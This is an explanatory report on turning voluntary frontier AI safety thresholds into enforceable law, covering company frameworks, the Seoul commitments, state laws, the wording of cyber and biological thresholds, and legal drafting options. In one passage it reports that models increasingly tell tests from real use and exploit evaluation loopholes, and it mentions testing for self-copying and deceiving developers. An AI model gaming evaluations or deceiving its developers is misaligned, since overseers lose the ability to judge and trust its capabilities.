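# Turning Voluntary Frontier AI Safety Thresholds into Enforceable Law

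## What voluntary safety thresholds are and why lawmakers took them up

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer describes how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about the risks it finds. "Frontier" models are the most advanced general-purpose models at a given time. Most frameworks contain thresholds, which are capabilities that require the developer to protect a model more strongly once the model has them. The usual example is the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The companies wrote their own thresholds and adopted them voluntarily. Since 2024, legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have turned parts of this practice into law, and members of the US Congress have proposed to go further.

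Anthropic calls its document a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, while the term in American state law is "frontier AI framework". The contents also differ. METR, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluations, compared twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe safeguards for released models and explain how the company will revise the document. Eleven deal with protecting a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, from theft. Only eight give conditions under which the company would halt development, and only nine contain capability thresholds, which leaves three with no such threshold for a legislature to make binding.

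### The if-then commitment

Where a framework has thresholds, they are usually conditional. If testing shows that a model has ability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place before doing Z, which may be releasing the model, training it further or even keeping it on a server. The fullest plain account of this idea is the Carnegie Endowment's *If-then commitments for AI risk reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023.

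Karnofsky's worked example concerns weapons advice. The "if" is a model that can coach a malicious person, step by step, to a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. He roughly defines this as a chance above 10 percent for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. The storage condition is necessary because anyone who holds the weights can remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy nor store the model.

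Testing whether a model meets the "if" condition is harder than stating the condition. In the ideal experiment, one group of novices would try to build the weapon with the model's help, and another would try with only textbooks and search engines. Researchers call the difference between the groups uplift, meaning the ability a person gains from the model over a stated baseline without it. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators use substitutes, ranging from laboratory exercises with a harmless pathogen to written questions about biology. Most tests in use when Karnofsky wrote were the kind that are easy to run, and their tasks were easier than building a weapon. A model that fails them is therefore probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may not have crossed it.

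Developers deal with this by leaving a buffer and acting when a model seems close to the threshold. In practice, they act when their tests can no longer show that the model lacks the ability, whereas the headline promise is to act when the model has it. A drafter has to choose between these two conditions. The choice became a practical one in 2025, when, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a series of scientific assessments with advisers from some thirty countries, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out help with biological weapons.

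Conditional commitments are appealing partly for political reasons. People who expect dangerous models next year can sign the same commitment as people who think such models will never arrive, because the skeptics expect it to require little beyond testing.

### Capability, risk and who is covered

The word "threshold" has several meanings, which play different roles in a law. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that calls for stated safeguards, as in the weapons example. A risk threshold sets how much expected harm is too much, in terms of likelihood and severity. Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to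 a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Koessler and her co-authors regard risk thresholds as the more principled tool because the goal is to limit harm. But estimates of risk from AI are very unreliable, and a company that must stay below a risk threshold has a reason to produce a low estimate. They therefore recommend deciding how much risk is acceptable, working back along the paths from model to harm to find the capability at which risk would exceed that level, and using that capability as the trigger for safeguards. They add that regulators are the most legitimate actors to decide the acceptable level. Few developers have followed these steps. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observed in the safety report that company frameworks typically have no explicit quantitative risk threshold. Every capability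 threshold still depends on a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, but companies have made that judgement privately and seldom written it down.

Thresholds based on computing power or revenue determine which developers or models a law covers. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) describe such a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a measurable quantity with a fixed value and subjects whatever exceeds it to more scrutiny. The usual quantity is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act sets it at 10^25. Current state laws add an annual revenue threshold of $500 million for their heavier duties.

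Developers can know their compute and revenue in advance, and outsiders can check both, but neither figure shows whether a model is dangerous. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. The experts disagreed about what compute thresholds are useful for, but widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk. Using one threshold to decide both which developers a law covers and which models need strict safeguards causes problems. If a law required very strict safeguards for every model above a compute threshold, it would burden harmless models and miss a small dangerous one. If it applied only to models with dangerous capabilities, each developer would decide, by its own tests, whether it was covered.

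Specialists do not agree on the vocabulary. The survey's organisers defined a "capability threshold" to include both an ability and the mitigations adequate for it, but warned that others use the term for the ability alone. They reserved "red line" for an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. A statute has to define any of these terms it uses.

As for subject matter, METR found three dangers to be the most common across the frameworks:

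- help with biological weapons, which many companies group with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones;
- cyber offence, where a model automates or strengthens attacks, for instance on critical infrastructure;
- automated AI research, where a model does the work of expert researchers and so speeds up the development of its successors.

Some companies also test whether a model can copy itself across servers and keep itself running, manipulate people on a large scale, or deceive its own developers. A few frameworks focus on other risks. Cohere's, for example, deals with malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

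### From company policies to the Seoul commitments

METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. Six companies published outlines of their safety policies shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own detailed frameworks by the next summit, held in Seoul the following May.

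At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, contains eight numbered promises. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. It would explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples, and monitor how close its models came to them. In the extreme, it would not develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold. Companies could define thresholds by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the context in which a model is used. A closing sentence, important for lawyers, reads "It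 should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

At the same summit, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for models that could help people build biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*.

Four more companies joined later, and the number of published frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. Ten of those twelve came from the original sixteen signatories. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai were not on METR's list in December 2025, ten months after the French summit. METR may have used a stricter definition of a framework than a signatory would. The commitments set no penalty for missing the deadline.

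### Why lawmakers stepped in

Karnofsky saw the voluntary stage as a trial run in which companies would try out thresholds and tests, standards bodies and auditors would follow, and regulators could then adopt what had proved workable, "imaginably" within about two years. In 2024 he thought it was too early to prescribe particular commitments. But he did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and he pointed out that capabilities get cheaper, which brings in developers who have made no commitments. He also suggested that early commitments include an escape clause, letting a developer drop them if a less careful rival came close to overtaking it. A law that binds all large developers weakens the case for such a clause, at least within its jurisdiction.

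The record since then gives his doubts some support. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of earlier voluntary pledges in which companies did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights, the safeguard that much of the weapons example depends on. That study did not test compliance with the frameworks themselves, and hardly anyone has, because most are recent, companies publish little about how they apply them, and no standard external audit exists. Companies can also revise their frameworks, which is sensible while the science is young but lets them change their own promises. METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and METR's *Published company policies*, an index of current documents, already lists version 3.1.

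Politics determined the form of the first American laws. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on providers of computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of scholars for advice. Their California Report found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and recommended an approach of "trust but verify". A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he called it a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026. It likewise finds that,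 across the states, modest bills that mirror industry practice became law and the most demanding ones failed. This is good evidence of what legislatures will pass, but not evidence that industry practice is enough.

Federal interest revived in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the White House briefly considered mandatory review before release but settled for a voluntary arrangement in June.

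### What "enforceable" requires

A threshold is enforceable only if someone other than the developer can prove that the developer broke it and impose a consequence. That requires five things: a duty, a party who owes it, a fact that can be proved, a body that can act, and a consequence. The table compares the Seoul commitments with a hypothetical law based on the weapons example.

| Element | Seoul commitments | Hypothetical law |
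|---|---|---|
| Duty | Set thresholds and act on them, voluntarily | Do not release a model that meets the "if" without the stated safeguards |
| Party who owes it | Companies that chose to sign | Every developer above a line in compute and revenue |
| Provable fact | A breach "should be possible to assess"; each company picks the measure | A result on a specified test, or the absence of a required test |
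| Body that can act | None | A regulator or attorney general with power to demand records |
| Consequence | None beyond reputation | A fine, or an order to withhold the model |

A legislature can supply four of the five by writing them down. The fifth, a provable fact, depends on what evaluators can measure and how the threshold is worded. Suppose a company promises safeguards once its model gives "meaningful" help to a novice, but also decides what counts as meaningful, designs the test and interprets the result. A prosecutor would then have to prove a breach of a standard that depends mainly on the company's own judgement. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce. They also warned of conflicts of interest, since a company may underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, and so stay below its own threshold.

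Compliance is also harder to prove when the duty is more ambitious. Anyone can check online whether a developer has published a framework. Checking whether the developer followed it requires access to internal records, and checking whether the framework kept risk at a tolerable level requires a science of risk estimation that does not yet exist. American states have so far mostly imposed duties that are easier to check.

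### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act, enacted in 2024, places binding duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to comply. Three US states have enacted frontier AI laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups their requirements around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were still pending in mid-2026.

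Congress has not enacted a frontier AI law. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the first version of the FRONTIER Act, with uniform national standards meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By December there were three proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026), and none would override stronger state laws.

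## What makes a company's threshold hard to enforce

California holds large developers to their own published frameworks, so a case against a developer would begin with its framework's wording. A lawyer needs to know which facts would prove that a model crossed a threshold and that the developer failed to respond. The lawyer can identify what the wording leaves out by asking seven questions.

1. Whose ability does the model raise? Help that lets a novice build a weapon is a different danger from help that saves an expert a week.
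2. Over what baseline? Uplift looks smaller when the comparison group already has good tools.
3. Which test measures the ability, and what result counts as crossing?
4. Who judges the result?
5. Which safeguard has to follow?
6. By when: before further training, before employees use the model, or before customers do?
7. Who may waive the requirement or change it?

Where a framework leaves one of these open, the company can answer it after the fact, when it already knows which answer suits it.

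### The wording of three frameworks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds of three leading developers, using OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025. OpenAI has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by running whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" automatically, for example, or by finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" in the same way. "Critical" covers, among other things, a model that can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker) in many well-defended critical systems without human involvement. Google DeepMind has a single threshold, which a model crosses when it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected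 harm "at severe scale".

Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Its policy used to describe some worrying cyber abilities and say that the right threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". Anterola and colleagues point out that the company dropped the category in February 2026 without settling the question. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and which Anthropic still listed as current in December, has no cyber threshold either. It does have two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for known types of weapon and one for novel ones.

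| Threshold | Whose ability | Baseline | Words that set the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Not stated | Not stated | "reasonably hardened", "operationally relevant" |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Not stated | A world without generative AI | "sufficient", "high impact", "severe scale" |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Not stated | "significantly help", "serious potential" |
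| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | The best AI models of 2023 | "functionally substitute" for one of perhaps a few hundred specialists |

None of the four specifies a test or a passing score. Anterola and colleagues note that companies often rely on unpublished internal tests, which makes it hard for anyone else to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

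OpenAI's cyber threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow. If a model broke into a reasonably well-defended test network on its own, that would be strong evidence that it had reached OpenAI's High level. Google DeepMind could accept the same result and still conclude, without breaking its commitments, that the model was below its own threshold, because it would also have to estimate how many attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do. Anterola and colleagues nevertheless think that the two thresholds describe roughly the same harm, and that a common version is feasible at this level. They don't think one is feasible for OpenAI's Critical level, which has no counterpart at the other two companies.

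In Google DeepMind's sentence, uplift is sufficient if it leads to harm at severe scale, so the threshold depends on the word "severe", and the sentence gives no number of deaths or dollars for it. A legislature can supply one. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Anthropic expressly declines to adopt a definition of this kind in its policy. It uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain-language sense that includes existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with California's law in separate compliance documents. A lawyer therefore has to establish which document the statute binds the company to, and it may not be the best-known one.

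Anthropic's threshold for known weapons uses the phrase "significantly help", and a trial could be decided by how the court interprets it. If six out of a hundred science graduates completed a set of laboratory steps using only search engines, and ten out of a hundred completed them with the model's help, the company's lawyer could call the gain of four percentage points insignificant. The prosecutor could answer that the success rate had risen by two-thirds, and a statistician could add that with groups of this size the difference may be chance. Each argument relies on a correct sense of "significant", and the policy gives a court no way to choose between them. "Meaningful", which is also common in this field, has the same defect.

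The threshold for novel weapons is better drafted. Its footnotes specify how well funded the team is, how scarce the specialists are, which year's models form the baseline and how harmful the weapon must be (comparable to COVID-19 or worse). An outside expert could at least design an experiment around those terms, but would still have to decide what it means for a model to "functionally substitute" for a leading specialist, and how often the model would have to succeed.

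### What happens after a model crosses the line

A threshold is also hard to enforce if reaching it doesn't oblige the company to do anything specific. A table in Anthropic's policy lists each threshold with the company's own plan and its recommendations for the whole industry. The demanding standards are in the recommendations. For known weapons, for example, a developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm through its products or stolen model weights. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because one company's restraint achieves little if its competitors carry on.

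The company's own plan for known weapons is firmer. Anthropic "will maintain or improve on" its existing protections, including classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) at least as robust as the first ones it deployed. Someone with access can check this because the promise sets a fixed point of comparison. Anthropic also says it expects to meet the recommended standard but cannot guarantee it against attackers who keep adapting. The company has therefore made a promise about safeguards that a prosecutor could use, but no promise about how much risk will remain.

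An exact deadline can still depend on the company's own decisions. Under its policy, Anthropic will publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public. The policy sets no deadline for making that determination.

Anthropic also makes most of the judgments under its policy. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment that follows from it. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Roughly once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. A full external review is compulsory only when the Long-Term Benefit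 Trust, an oversight body within the company's governance, asks for one, or when a report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and its executives, its board or the trust decide whether the redactions are significant.

Anthropic can waive a commitment by changing its policy, and no outside body has to agree. The board approves changes after consulting the trust, and Anthropic publishes each new version with a list of changes, which is a more orderly process than many companies describe. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Its firmest promises to delay now depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will hold back until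 it can show that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so a prosecutor would have to prove what the company believed about its rivals to establish a breach.

Anthropic's handling of cyber risk shows that a company can do much more than its written commitments require. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* in April 2026 that Anthropic had still not added cyber to its list of risks, even though it had just restricted its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. By October, Anthropic's general models blocked most cyber work, and vetted security professionals could apply for three tiers of fuller access, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). On November 30, Anthropic postponed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against hacking. Its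 chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

These measures are serious and costly, but no published cyber threshold required them. As a result, nobody outside the company can tell whether six weeks is long enough, or whether releasing the model on schedule would have broken a commitment. The next chief executive, or another company, could decide against similar measures without breaking any commitment.

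### How common the gaps are

METR compared twelve published frameworks and found that nine set capability thresholds, eight state conditions for halting development, nine state conditions for halting deployment, nine say how often the company will run its evaluations, and all twelve describe some accountability mechanism. METR counted a threshold whether or not anyone could prove that a model had crossed it, so these figures are best read as an upper limit on what a regulator could use.

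In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI looked more closely at what these frameworks commit companies to. They assessed twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published each of the 780 judgements with supporting quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent.

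They also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 percent, the score a hypothetical company would get if it matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most hedged major steps like pausing development with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who made the final decision or had a veto. Several measured their own risk against that of competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry. Companies also tended to promise future safeguards instead of naming them in advance.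 Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies accountable.

The percentages need careful interpretation. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper whose lead author also worked on this study, and it holds a young industry to the standards of industries with decades of practice. The researchers acknowledge that the scores involve judgement. The scores also measure whether a commitment is written down, not whether it is good or the company keeps it. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its 34 percent score applies to an older version. The findings about wording are more reliable than the ranking because the study publishes the quotations, which anyone can check.

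The two studies' findings on accountability seem to conflict. METR found accountability mechanisms in all twelve frameworks, but in the scoring study the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. This is probably because METR counted any mechanism, while the scoring study looked for particular ones described in some detail.

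The 75 percent ceiling for governance is the most useful figure for a drafter. It means that one company's document or another already contains good answers to questions such as who decides and who checks, and a legislature could require all large developers to adopt them. The 39 percent ceiling for risk analysis is less encouraging, because even a framework that combined the best parts of all twelve would leave much of the measurement problem unsolved.

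### The Opus 4.7 case

In April 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, crossed its biological threshold for novel weapons. The threshold then covered models that could significantly help "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" produce weapons that could do more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic did not assess Opus 4.7 as having crossed it, according to the technology site All Things How.

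Read literally, the sentence covers almost any scientific project. A team backed by experts already knows most of what it needs, but an assistant that summarises the literature, corrects a protocol and writes the analysis code would still help it significantly, including on this project. Yet the assistant might not provide the hardest part, knowledge that very few people have. Anthropic clearly did not apply the sentence that broadly. In Mowshowitz's account, it reasoned about biology mostly by comparison. It had been comfortable with the stronger Mythos, and Opus 4.7 was weaker. That is a sensible way to evaluate a model, but it makes one judgement depend on an earlier one by the same company.

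On May 26 Anthropic changed the threshold to the version about substituting for a world-leading specialist, in its words "to better track the threat model of concern". Two days later it published the system card, or evaluation report, for its next model, Opus 4.8. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, which records changes in companies' documents, notes that Anthropic called the new wording a clarification and not a substantive revision.

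A lawyer would probably dispute that description. The new threshold requires more help from the model, raising the standard from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute". It also describes a richer team, which makes the threshold easier to reach if money can make up for what the model lacks. The harm required fell from worse than COVID-19 to comparable with it. Whether the new threshold is stricter overall therefore depends on the model being tested.

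Anthropic may well have made the revision in good faith, and the new text is clearer than the old. But if a statute had bound the company to the April wording, a prosecutor would have argued that Opus 4.7 gave significant help, and cited the May revision as proof that the old wording covered more than the company liked. The company would have cited the same revision as proof of what it had meant all along, and a court would have found little in the text to decide between them.

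Even with clearer wording, the company still judges whether its own model has crossed the threshold. In July Anthropic treated another model, Claude Opus 5, as able to help with known weapons but not novel ones. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, it ran both automated tests and tests with human participants, and concluded that the model could not replace the specialised expertise. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined that finding from outside, using the public evidence, and drew attention to how much it depended on labour-intensive tests. Such tests are slow and expensive to repeat, so a regulator would have trouble checking the finding independently.

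### The defence of loose wording

Companies have a serious argument for leaving terms open. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It also says that fixed lists of controls for future models proved "overly rigid". It prefers to require a strong argument for safety, in any form, but admits that developers may disagree greatly about what counts as a good argument.

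The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, contained several exact figures. The company was to run evaluations every three months, spend 1 percent of computing power on drawing out a model's full abilities, and keep a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it tested and the danger point. After a year, Anthropic reported where it had fallen short. One round of evaluations was three days late, some tests omitted basic techniques for improving a model's performance, and the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. The company found that the three-month schedule pushed its teams to test often at the expense of thoroughness, and that nobody could yet predict the right buffer size. In October 2024 it moved to a six-month schedule and replaced the other figures with general requirements.

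This episode can be read as an argument against putting exact figures into law, because the figures were partly arbitrary and a law that had copied them would have enforced bad science. But it can also be read as support for precise terms, since Anthropic could report a three-day lapse only because its policy contained a date. A policy that depends on when a company finds a risk "significant" provides no comparable way to measure a delay.

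Developers can also game a fixed test, and models may now do so too. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. If a statute named one test and one passing score, developers could train towards that score, and the statute could remain in force long after the score had stopped being informative. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof can leave society exposed.

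A numerical threshold can also be ambiguous, because people can disagree about what the number should multiply and what to compare the result with. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the most quantitative in its policy. One way to cross it is for AI progress to run at double the expected rate, with automation plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain, or two years' progress in one. But in April 2026 the company had to explain that it meant twice the progress, not twice the productivity of its researchers. In July it had to settle whether steady progress would count if AI was only making up for a slowdown elsewhere. It decided that this would not count, even if progress would have been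 dramatically slower without AI, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

These arguments are strong against writing a particular test or list of controls into a framework or statute, but much weaker as a defence of the other gaps. Immature science does not prevent a company from naming the group of people whose ability matters, stating a baseline year, recording its reasons before release, or letting someone else judge the result. Anthropic partly accepts this, writing that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. An outside judge could make "significantly help" workable by giving the words a settled meaning over a series of decisions, much as courts do with "reasonable" care.

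## Choosing the legal form

A drafter who wants to make a threshold binding has to decide who will give its words a precise meaning, and whether that will happen before or after a developer releases a model. The company can do it in its own framework, a court can do it when someone brings a case, or a regulator can do it in a published rule or a decision on each model. This gives four legal forms:

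- a duty to publish a framework and follow it;
- a general standard, such as a ban on releases that create unreasonable risk;
- a common threshold that a regulator sets by rule;
- a requirement to obtain approval before release.

A drafter could use any of the four legal forms for OpenAI's High threshold for cyber capability, which covers automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". The illustrative clauses below do not come from any statute or bill, and a real law would need to define their terms.

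### One threshold in four clauses

A publish-and-follow clause leaves OpenAI's words in OpenAI's document:

> *Illustration.* A large frontier developer shall publish a framework that defines the cyber capability at which it will apply stronger safeguards, names the test for that capability, and lists the safeguards. The developer shall not release a model that has the capability, as the framework defines it, until the listed safeguards are in place.

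Under this clause, which resembles California's approach, an enforcer would have to prove which version of the framework applied on the release date, that the model met the company's definition, and that a listed safeguard was missing. It would be hardest to prove that the model met the definition, because OpenAI could say it meant something else by "reasonably hardened". Procedural breaches are much easier to prove. If the framework promised a test and the company's records contain no result, the enforcer doesn't have to argue about the threshold. A company could also avoid the clause by loosening its definition a week before release, unless the statute delays when such changes take effect.

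A general standard leaves the company's wording aside and forbids the danger itself:

> *Illustration.* A developer shall not release a model if the release creates an unreasonable risk of automated cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended systems.

The enforcer would have to prove what the model could do at the time of release, how far the safeguards reduced the danger, and that a reasonable developer would not have accepted the remaining risk. It would not have to prove that an attack had occurred. If OpenAI's staff had concluded that the model reached the company's own High threshold, and the company released it without the usual safeguards, a court could treat that as evidence of unreasonable risk. A weak framework would not protect the company. But both sides would need expert witnesses, and other developers would not learn what the clause means until a court ruled, perhaps years later.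 A code of practice can give them guidance sooner by describing conduct that counts as compliance, as in the EU.

A regulator's rule replaces the vague words with a measurement:

> *Illustration.* A developer shall not give the public access to a model that takes control of at least three of the ten networks in the regulator's published test without human help, unless the safeguards in the regulator's schedule are in place.

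Here the enforcer would have to prove a test score, public access and a missing safeguard, but not that the model was dangerous. The company could argue little except that the test was run incorrectly. The figures three and ten are invented, and choosing real ones would be most of the regulator's work. The US government's biosafety manual follows this pattern, with numbered levels for dangerous organisms and containment measures for each. Anthropic modelled the levels in its first policy on that manual.

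An approval clause changes who has to prove what:

> *Illustration.* A developer shall not release a covered model until the regulator has approved the release. The regulator shall approve it only if the developer shows that the model cannot automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or that its safeguards reliably prevent such use.

Under an approval clause, the developer would have to convince the regulator that a release was safe enough, and an enforcer would have to prove only that the developer released a covered model without approval. Inconclusive test results would therefore count against release, whereas under the other clauses they help the developer because the enforcer has to prove its case. The regulator still needs a criterion for its decision, which can be as loose as "unreasonable risk" or as exact as a test score.

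### The costs of rules and standards

In law, a rule fixes in advance what people may not do, while a standard leaves that to be judged later. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared their costs. Rules usually cost more to write, because the lawmaker has to decide beforehand what to prohibit. Standards usually cost more to use, because everyone subject to them has to predict what a court would decide, and the court then has to decide it.

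A rule is therefore worth its cost when enough decisions depend on it. Suppose a rule costs F more to write than a standard but saves d each time someone assesses a release. Over N releases, the rule is cheaper if N × d > F. With invented figures, a cyber test that costs $20 million to develop and saves $500,000 per release would break even after 40 releases. Ten developers with four releases a year each would reach that number in one year, so if the test became obsolete in six months, a standard would have been cheaper. Speed limits easily recover their cost because they apply to millions of drivers. By contrast, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American firms at the frontier at five to ten.

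Administrative cost alone might therefore favour standards for frontier AI. But Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with a rule they can easily look up than with a standard that courts define only after they have acted. Courts can order compensation for most harms, but after a catastrophic cyberattack, a ruling that the release was unreasonable would come too late to prevent the damage, and the company might be unable to pay for it. Greater potential harm therefore justifies spending more to set a threshold that developers can see in advance.

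Kaplow separates when a law's content is set from how complex it is, so a rule need not be simple. A cyber rule could set one threshold score for public access, a lower one for downloadable weights and a higher one for vetted security firms, and each developer would still know beforehand which threshold applied. Drafters can therefore avoid a single crude number without resorting to vague wording.

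### Making the company's own plan binding

The theory behind publish-and-follow laws comes from *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003). Management-based regulation requires a firm to plan how it will serve a public goal, and often to carry out the plan, but lets the firm choose the measures. A government can instead prescribe equipment or methods, which works when firms are alike and their technology is stable. It can also prescribe a result, such as an emissions limit, which works when it can measure the result at reasonable cost. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that the case for management-based regulation is strongest where neither condition holds, because firms then know much more than the government about their own risks.

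Frontier AI mostly fits that description. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and although the leading firms are few and fairly similar, their methods change quickly.

Under rules that the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996, each meat and poultry plant writes a plan that identifies the points where it can control contamination and sets a limit for each. The plant also records what it does when a limit is exceeded. The government does not approve the plans in advance, but its inspectors can read the records and take their own samples. The department also set its own limits for E. coli and Salmonella. An AI law could similarly combine the company's plan with a few outside measurements. However, a federal appeals court held in 2001 that the Salmonella limits exceeded the department's statutory authority, so an AI law that relies on such measurements should authorise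 them expressly.

Coglianese and Lazer model a firm as deciding first whether to plan and then whether to implement the plan. A firm that cares only about money implements its plan if doing so makes money or costs less than the expected penalty for failing to implement, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. If safeguards would cost a developer $50 million in delayed sales, and breaking its framework carried a one-in-five chance of a $100 million fine, the expected penalty would be only $20 million, so the developer would save money by breaking the framework.

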